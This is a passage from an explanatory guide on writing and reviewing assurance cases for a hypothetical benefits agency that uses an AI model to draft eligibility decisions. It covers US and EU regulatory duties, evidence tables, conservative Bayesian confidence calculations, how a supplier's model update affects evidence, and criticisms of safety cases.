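Suppose first that the invented benefits agency is part of the US federal government. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for deciding claims for critical benefits. It is safer for the agency to accept that the minimum practices for high-impact AI apply than to argue that the caseworker, not the draft, is the basis for each decision. Human oversight does not by itself exempt a system from this category, and caseworkers who see mostly good drafts may sign some without reading them closely. To make the argument, the agency would also have to put its reasons in writing and publish a summary.

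The 600 test claims, the replayed claims and the expert checks serve as the agency's pre-deployment testing. The impact assessment has to describe the expected improvement over existing agency processes. Since the benefit is new and no such process exists, the agency can offer its staged comparison with pairs of caseworkers instead and explain why it chose them. Someone at the agency who did not help develop the system has to review the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk has to sign it.

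The first month of live drafts, covering 5% of claims, could qualify as a pilot. It is unclear whether claimants "interact with" a model that only caseworkers see, but the agency can let them opt out anyway. It should offer that choice before randomly assigning claims to the model or to caseworkers, because the two groups would no longer be comparable if only people assigned to the model could leave. The results would still describe only claimants willing to take part.

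The agency would have to change one part of its plan, because OMB requires timely human review and a chance to appeal when appropriate, and nine months is a long time for someone refused an income. It could add a reconsideration by a second caseworker within, say, three weeks. This would help claimants and supply some labels much earlier, though still mainly for contested refusals.

Suppose the agency is in an EU country and launches in March 2027. The AI Act classes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits as stand-alone high-risk uses, so its high-risk requirements apply from 2 December 2027. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, but a draft that states whether a claimant is eligible, and for how much, is hard to describe as preparatory. The agency built its own application on a supplier's model, so it should expect to have a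 provider's duties. Data protection and administrative law apply from the first day.

The agency can use the nine months between launch and that date to prepare. It already has metrics and thresholds fixed before testing: a target of 0.5%, a limit of 2% and a rule for passing each gate. It still has to write the declaration of accuracy, which must separate facts checked against documents from judgements made under the agency's own reading of the rules. Its weekly expert sample can form the core of the monitoring plan. Staff also need a procedure for deciding whether a wrongful refusal is a serious incident and who will report it.

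Neither OMB nor the AI Act sets a maximum error rate for benefit decisions. The agency would itself have to defend the 2% figure, which implies 800 bad drafts a year, and a reviewer or a market surveillance authority could reasonably find it too high.

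## Writing the assurance case and having it challenged

By now the hypothetical benefits agency has test results, a silent trial and a plan for going live. In the assurance case, it has to explain why these justify letting real decisions depend on the model's drafts. This also gives an opponent of the project a specific argument to challenge.

### The case for the first live month

The agency's assurance case covers only one month. Its top claim is that caseworkers may reasonably decide up to 170 new claims from the model's drafts if an independent expert checks each draft first and a caseworker signs each decision. The top claim also specifies that the model takes no part in appeals, sends nothing to claimants and changes no records, and that the agency uses only the version it tested. Anyone who wants to use the model for a second month, or to decide more than 170 claims, has to make a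 new case.

The agency then splits the top claim into seven sub-claims. This is its first draft:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Kind of evidence | Main defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model cannot act outside its limits | An engineer inspected its permissions and tried to get round them | Inspection | Staff paste appeal papers into the model |
| Drafts state the claimant's declared income correctly | Clerks found the right figure in 199 of 200 drafts | Comparison with documents | Live claims include photographs that the test forms did not |
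| The agency's reading of the rules is defensible | The responsible official published it after taking legal advice | Legal authority | A court reads a rule differently |
| At most 2% of drafts contain a serious error | Experts found none in 194 random drafts from the silent trial | Expert judgement | Experts overlook errors |
| Decisions made from drafts are about as good as those of two caseworkers | Reviewers found serious errors in six of 600 decisions made from drafts and seven of 600 made by pairs | Staged comparison | Reviewers overlook errors that the drafts cause |
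| Experts and caseworkers will stop most bad drafts, and the agency can reverse the rest | Planted errors, and a rehearsal in which staff corrected a wrong decision | Experiment | Checks become hasty as the queue grows |
| The live model is the one the agency tested | Version records, and a daily replay of 50 old claims | Records and replay | The supplier changes the model without notice |

Only the sub-claim about income rests on ground truth. The comparison with pairs of caseworkers is less reassuring than it looks, because its 95% interval runs from about 1.3 percentage points better to 1 point worse. One point worse would mean fewer than two extra errors among 170 claims, which the agency can accept while experts check everything. Over a full year it would mean 400 extra errors, so the same evidence would not justify a full release.

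The agency lists its untested assumptions separately. It assumes that next month's claims will resemble those in the silent trial, that the experts will be as careful with live drafts as they were in the trial, and that enough caseworkers will remain to take the work back. It names a person to monitor each assumption.

The weakest sub-claim is the one about serious errors, because the experts caught only 20 of 40 planted errors. If they also miss half of the model's own errors, 194 clean reviews leave an upper bound of about 3%, which is above the agency's limit. The safeguard has the same weakness, because an error that experts can't see would be missed both in the trial and in their check during live use. The agency therefore can't treat the trial and the expert check as two separate protections against that kind of error.

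The case also states when the agency will stop using the drafts. It will do so on the same day if:

- the experts find a third serious error among the month's drafts
- a decision based on a draft causes harm that the agency can't reverse
- the experts catch fewer planted errors than the case assumes
- the supplier changes the model, or the daily replay shows a change that nobody can explain
- a court rejects a reading of the rules that the drafts rely on
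- too few caseworkers are available to take the claims back.

The error count alone would be an unreliable warning. Even at a true error rate of 2%, experts who catch half the errors would find three or more in only about one month in four, because there are only 170 drafts. That is why the other conditions matter, and why permission lapses after a month unless the responsible official renews it.

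### Evidence that fails together

A case with several kinds of favourable evidence looks stronger than a case with one, but how much stronger depends on whether the evidence could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose the agency thinks there is a 20% chance that its model misreads the new rule on lodgers, and it has two checks, a set of synthetic test claims and a model judge. If the model does misread the rule, each check has a 20% chance of missing the error, and if it doesn't, neither check reports one.

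One clean result lowers the chance of a misreading from 20% to about 5%. If the two checks fail independently, a second clean result lowers it to 1%. But if the same underlying model wrote the test claims and acts as the judge, a misreading of the rule in the intended answers will probably recur in the grading. The judge will then almost certainly miss a fault that the test missed, so its clean result leaves the chance of a misreading near 5%.

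The probability that both checks miss a fault is the probability that one misses it, multiplied by the probability that the other misses it *given that the first has*. People tend to leave out the condition. If nobody can estimate the conditional probability, the agency should count only the stronger of the two results. It can also look for a check that would fail for different reasons, such as having a caseworker decide 50 lodger claims from the regulation itself without seeing any model's summary of it.

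Engineers have struggled for decades to work out how much confidence an assurance case justifies. A British defence standard of 1996 recommended supporting a claim with two diverse lines of argument but gave no guidance on how much confidence that would justify, according to *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011).

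### What 194 clean reviews should do to an opinion

Bayes' rule shows how far a result should change someone's mind. Suppose that before the silent trial the responsible official thinks there is a 70% chance that the serious error rate is 0.5% and a 30% chance that it is 2%. The odds in favor of the lower rate are 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.33 to 1.

If the rate is 0.5%, the chance of 194 clean reviews is 0.995¹⁹⁴, or 37.8%. If it is 2%, the chance is 0.98¹⁹⁴, or 2.0%. The result is about 19 times as likely under the lower rate. Multiplying the odds by 19 gives about 44 to 1, so the official should now be about 98% confident.

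If reviewers miss half of all serious errors, they find them in only 0.25% or 1% of drafts. The chances of 194 clean reviews become 61.5% and 14.2%, which differ by a factor of only 4.3. The odds rise to about 10 to 1, and the official's confidence to about 91%. The official would need about 390 clean reviews to get back to 98% confidence.

The result also depends on the starting figure. A sceptic who began at 30% would reach 89% after the same 194 reviews, even with perfect reviewers. The official also considered only two possible rates, but the true rate could be another, such as 1% or 5%.

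### Conservative Bayesian inference

A full Bayesian analysis requires assigning a probability to every possible error rate, and few people can do this honestly. They may choose a convenient mathematical curve instead, which adds beliefs they never held. When the data contain few or no failures, those added beliefs can largely determine the result.

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini and others developed for safety-critical systems, avoids this. The assessor states only what they can defend, such as "I am 70% confident that the rate is at most 0.5%." The method then uses whichever set of beliefs consistent with that statement gives the least favourable conclusion.

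Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, prove what the worst case looks like for a claim that the rate is at most *p*. All the assessor's confidence sits exactly at the stated rate, *ε*, and all the doubt sits just above *p*, where the claim is false but errors are as rare as they can be. With starting confidence *θ* and *n* clean reviews, the assessor is entitled to a confidence of at least

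*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ],

as long as *p* is greater than *ε*.

For a limit of 2%, this is the same calculation as in the official's example, and gives 98%. That example is the worst case, so the official can keep the figure without believing that only two rates are possible. But the figure is the confidence that the rate is at most 2%, not that it is 0.5%. For a limit of 1%, the guaranteed confidence is 86%. For the 0.5% target, it stays at 70% however many clean reviews there are, because the official has given no reason to prefer a rate of 0.5% to one of 0.51%.

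Without further evidence, the method requires high starting confidence. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues show that an assessor who has doubt *x* that the failure rate is below *y*, and no other evidence, can put the chance of failure on the next case no lower than *x* + *y* − *xy*, because if the doubt is justified, the system might always fail. For the benefits agency, that is 0.3 + 0.005 − 0.0015, or about 30%. To bring it down to 2% without any reviews, the official would have to start out 98.5% confident. After 194 clean reviews, though, the worst-case chance that the next draft contains a serious error falls to about 0.6%, provided that the reviewers miss nothing.

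Assessors who begin with good reasons to be confident need to do less testing, which makes it tempting to start with high confidence. In an example about self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues calculate how many miles without a death would justify 95% confidence that the cars are as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer needs 69 million miles, while one who starts 10% confident needs 476 million.

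Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the starting figure on how often similar systems, after similar checks, turned out to be as good as their makers thought. The benefits agency has no such record, but it can ask several people outside the project for a figure before the silent trial, and report the result for the lowest answer as well as the middle one. The agency must not raise the starting figure because the trial is going well and then use the trial to update it, since that would count the same evidence twice.

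The worst case depends on the question, so beliefs that are cautious for one measure can be optimistic for another. Records can also mislead if they don't separate false alarms from missed dangers. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. The agency should therefore record wrongful refusals and wrongful payments separately. The paper does not model doubtful labels, which are the agency's main problem, so the agency has to make its own correction for missed errors.

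A simpler formula, from *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024), shows that the agency can gain more by removing doubts about its argument than by claiming a lower failure rate. The formula multiplies the claimed rate by the probability that the argument for it is right, then adds the worst plausible rate multiplied by the probability that the argument is wrong. If the agency is 90% confident that the rate is at most 0.5%, and sure that it is no worse than 10%, the bound is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.45%. Claiming a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence would lower the bound only to 1.09%, while raising the confidence in the 0.5% claim to 99% would lower it to about 0.6%.

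### Frameworks for the written case

The published frameworks all use claims, arguments and evidence but differ in how much a case should cover. The widest is the University of York's BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) puts an ethical argument at the top, about whether benefits, risks and limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed. Below it are an argument about the whole system, including its staff and setting, and then arguments about the model itself. Important links have a separate "confidence argument", for instance about why the list of hazards is likely to be complete.

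The benefits agency's table has no equivalent of that top layer. One of York's ethical claims is that no group should bear the risks without sharing the benefits. If 5% of claimants are self-employed, the first month will include eight or nine of their claims, and the agency could meet its overall limit while getting several of those claims wrong. The agency should add a sub-claim about such groups or, if it has too little evidence for one, leave those groups out of the first month.

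Habli and colleagues also give an example of why the layers need to connect. A system for treating sepsis recommended large, sudden changes in the dose of a blood-pressure drug in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. The team traced this clinical hazard to the way it had trained the model, changed the training, and reduced the figure to 8%. That is still more than twice the clinicians' rate, so somebody outside the technical team has to decide whether it is acceptable. The paper illustrates parts of the framework with examples like this one but does not work through a complete case.

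CSIRO's framework is a set of patterns for particular problems. Besides the marginal-risk pattern used in the tender case, Lee and colleagues offer one for hazards found only through testing or use. The developer enforces limits on the system, explains the cause of each new hazard, fixes it, and shows that the remaining risk is below a threshold. Suppose an expert notices that the model's drafts count a lodger's deposit as income. The agency finds that the model is retrieving guidance for an older benefit and removes that guidance. It then needs to test the fix on new lodger claims, because the model could succeed on the original ones for some other reason. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of reasoning is prone to confirmation bias.

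Their pattern for changing systems requires a formal procedure for each update, a comparison with the previous version, indicators that stay within set bounds, and a record of who approved the change. In their example, an update passes if it shows "no statistically significant degradation", but a deployer should use a non-inferiority margin here too.

Other researchers want software to keep the case up to date. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao describes a prototype in which each claim is a machine-readable record containing a measure, its value, the test conditions and a digital fingerprint of the component tested. Claims can depend on each other. In one example, a system counts as truthful only if its data are certified and its search component finds enough of the relevant documents. If a claim loses its support, the software blocks the release.

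This would prevent a common failure, in which a team changes the system and forgets which results no longer apply. But the software can check only whether a number is above its threshold, not whether it measures the right thing. A deployer that rents a model also can't fingerprint it. The benefits agency could fingerprint its prompt, its documents and its own code, but would have to trust the supplier's version number for the model.

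### What a supplier's update does to the evidence

After a model update, the agency's reading of the rules, its test claims and its inspection of the model's permissions remain valid. But the silent trial, the comparison with pairs of caseworkers and the validation of the model judge apply to a version the agency no longer uses. The agency also needs to review the planted errors, since the new version may make mistakes that are harder to spot.

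Reviews of the old version still count as evidence if the new version is probably no worse. Zhao and colleagues derive a conservative formula for this case, which the agency can apply to its own figures. If reviewers make no mistakes, 194 reviews of the old version found no errors, and there is 90% confidence that the update made nothing worse, the formula guarantees only 68% confidence that the new version's error rate is at most 2%. The official had 98% confidence that the old version met the same limit.

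The fall is so large because old reviews can't reduce the 10% doubt about the update. A flawless old version followed by a bad new one would have produced the same reviews. The agency needs 144 clean reviews of the new version to reach 95% confidence in it. If it ignored the old reviews and could justify starting again at 70%, it would need 139, so the old evidence would have saved it no reviews. If it were 99% sure that the update was no worse, ten new reviews would be enough.

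The value of old evidence after a model change depends mostly on what the agency knows about that change. The agency has a way to justify relying on this evidence if the supplier explains what it altered and lets customers run both versions side by side for a month, but almost none if the supplier changes the model overnight. The agency should ask for a fixed version and a notice period in its contract, and return to the old process if it gets neither.

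Similar reasoning applies when the model stays the same but the setting changes, for example when the agency opens the service to a new region. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives a worked example on self-driving cars in which 1,000 failure-free cases from the old setting provide about as much evidence as 120 from the new one. That figure depends on the example's starting assumptions, including 90% confidence that the new setting is no more dangerous than the old one.

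### Objections to assurance cases

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has long argued that assurance cases encourage confirmation bias. People asked to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. In the benefits example, a project team that has spent a year on the model may well dismiss an odd draft as a matter of style.

The best-known failure is the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The 2009 Nimrod Review found that the safety case had become a paperwork exercise, carried out by people who already assumed the aircraft was safe because it had been in service for decades. The work on the safety case was an opportunity to find the dangerous design, which had been there all along.

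Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, make a related criticism of safety cases for the most advanced AI models. They argue that developers tend to write them after building the model, to justify releasing it, when a safety case should influence decisions from the start. An aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering choices made throughout its development, not merely because it didn't crash in testing. They also criticise a published template that puts evidence directly beneath a claim, with no argument for why the evidence is enough.

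The criticism is fair, but it only partly applies to an organisation that buys a model. The benefits agency had no say in the model's training, though it chose the task, the limits, the definition of a serious error and the checks. Starting the assurance case before making those choices could have changed them, whereas a case started after the silent trial could do little more than describe them.

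A more basic objection is that nobody has shown that assurance cases make systems safer. Habli and colleagues, who favour them, concede that industries adopt them on "face validity rather than conclusive evidence of their utility". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that developers would do better to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, which answers Greenblatt but doesn't show that cases make systems safer.

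### Independent review and explicit defeaters

The usual remedy for confirmation bias is to have someone else look for faults. In at least one well-documented case, this changed the outcome. When Britain licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s, its emergency shutdown software had to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues recount that the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant's safety case found that once in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could provide more of the protection. Regulators accepted the weaker claim, and later testing supported it.

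One case can't show how often review works, and Sizewell B had unusually expert and well-funded critics. Britain's nuclear regulator has since asked for a team independent of the supplier to check the finished software. The benefits agency can do the same on a smaller scale by paying a reviewer who doesn't report to the project and whose fee doesn't depend on the conclusion.

Writing down and answering defeaters, the reasons the case might be wrong, is an easier remedy and part of an approach called Assurance 2.0. It makes doubts harder to overlook, but the people writing the case can still list only weak ones. There seems to be no good evidence yet on whether the practice leads to better decisions. The agency can at least collect defeaters from caseworkers, claimants' groups and the clerks who open the post, and publish the ones it could not answer.

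It can also test its reviewer the way it tests its caseworkers. For example, a colleague could put five faults into a copy of the case, such as a bound calculated from the wrong sample size or a test that the supplier ran on itself. If the reviewer finds only one of the five, a favourable report from that reviewer is weak evidence that the case is sound.

### What a reviewer should ask, and when to refuse

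A reviewer with only a day to spend on the case could start with these questions:

- Exactly which decisions, claimants and model version does the claim cover?
- Who chose the thresholds and the starting confidence, and on what date?
- What share of planted errors did the experts catch, and how closely did those errors resemble real ones?
- How many rounds of testing did the team run, including the ones that failed?
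- Which pieces of evidence share a model, an author or a reading of the rules?
- Which group of claimants has the least evidence behind it?
- What has changed since the tests, and how would the agency know?
- Who can stop the model tonight, and have they practised doing it?

However good the rest of the case is, the reviewer should refuse it if the evidence can't rule out an intolerable error rate, if nobody has measured how many errors the experts miss, or if every favourable result depends on one model's judgement. The same applies if the agency can't tell which version is running, if it moved a threshold after seeing the results without testing again on new cases, or if a likely error would cause irreversible harm. Leaving out failed tests should also be grounds for refusal, because the reviewer can no longer trust the team's other numbers.

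By these standards, the reviewer should refuse the agency's first draft. The agency's experts catch only about half of serious errors, so their 194 clean reviews do not rule out a serious error rate of 2%. The agency can fix this in either of two ways. If it lowers the two rates in its gate to allow for the missed errors, the model needs 391 clean reviews to pass, which is 197 more than it has. The extra reviews would take about 100 hours of expert time, at half an hour each. If the experts instead decide each claim before opening the model's draft, and so catch 85% of errors, 229 clean reviews made that way would be enough. Until the agency has one of these sets of clean reviews, the silent trial continues and caseworkers keep deciding claims without the model.
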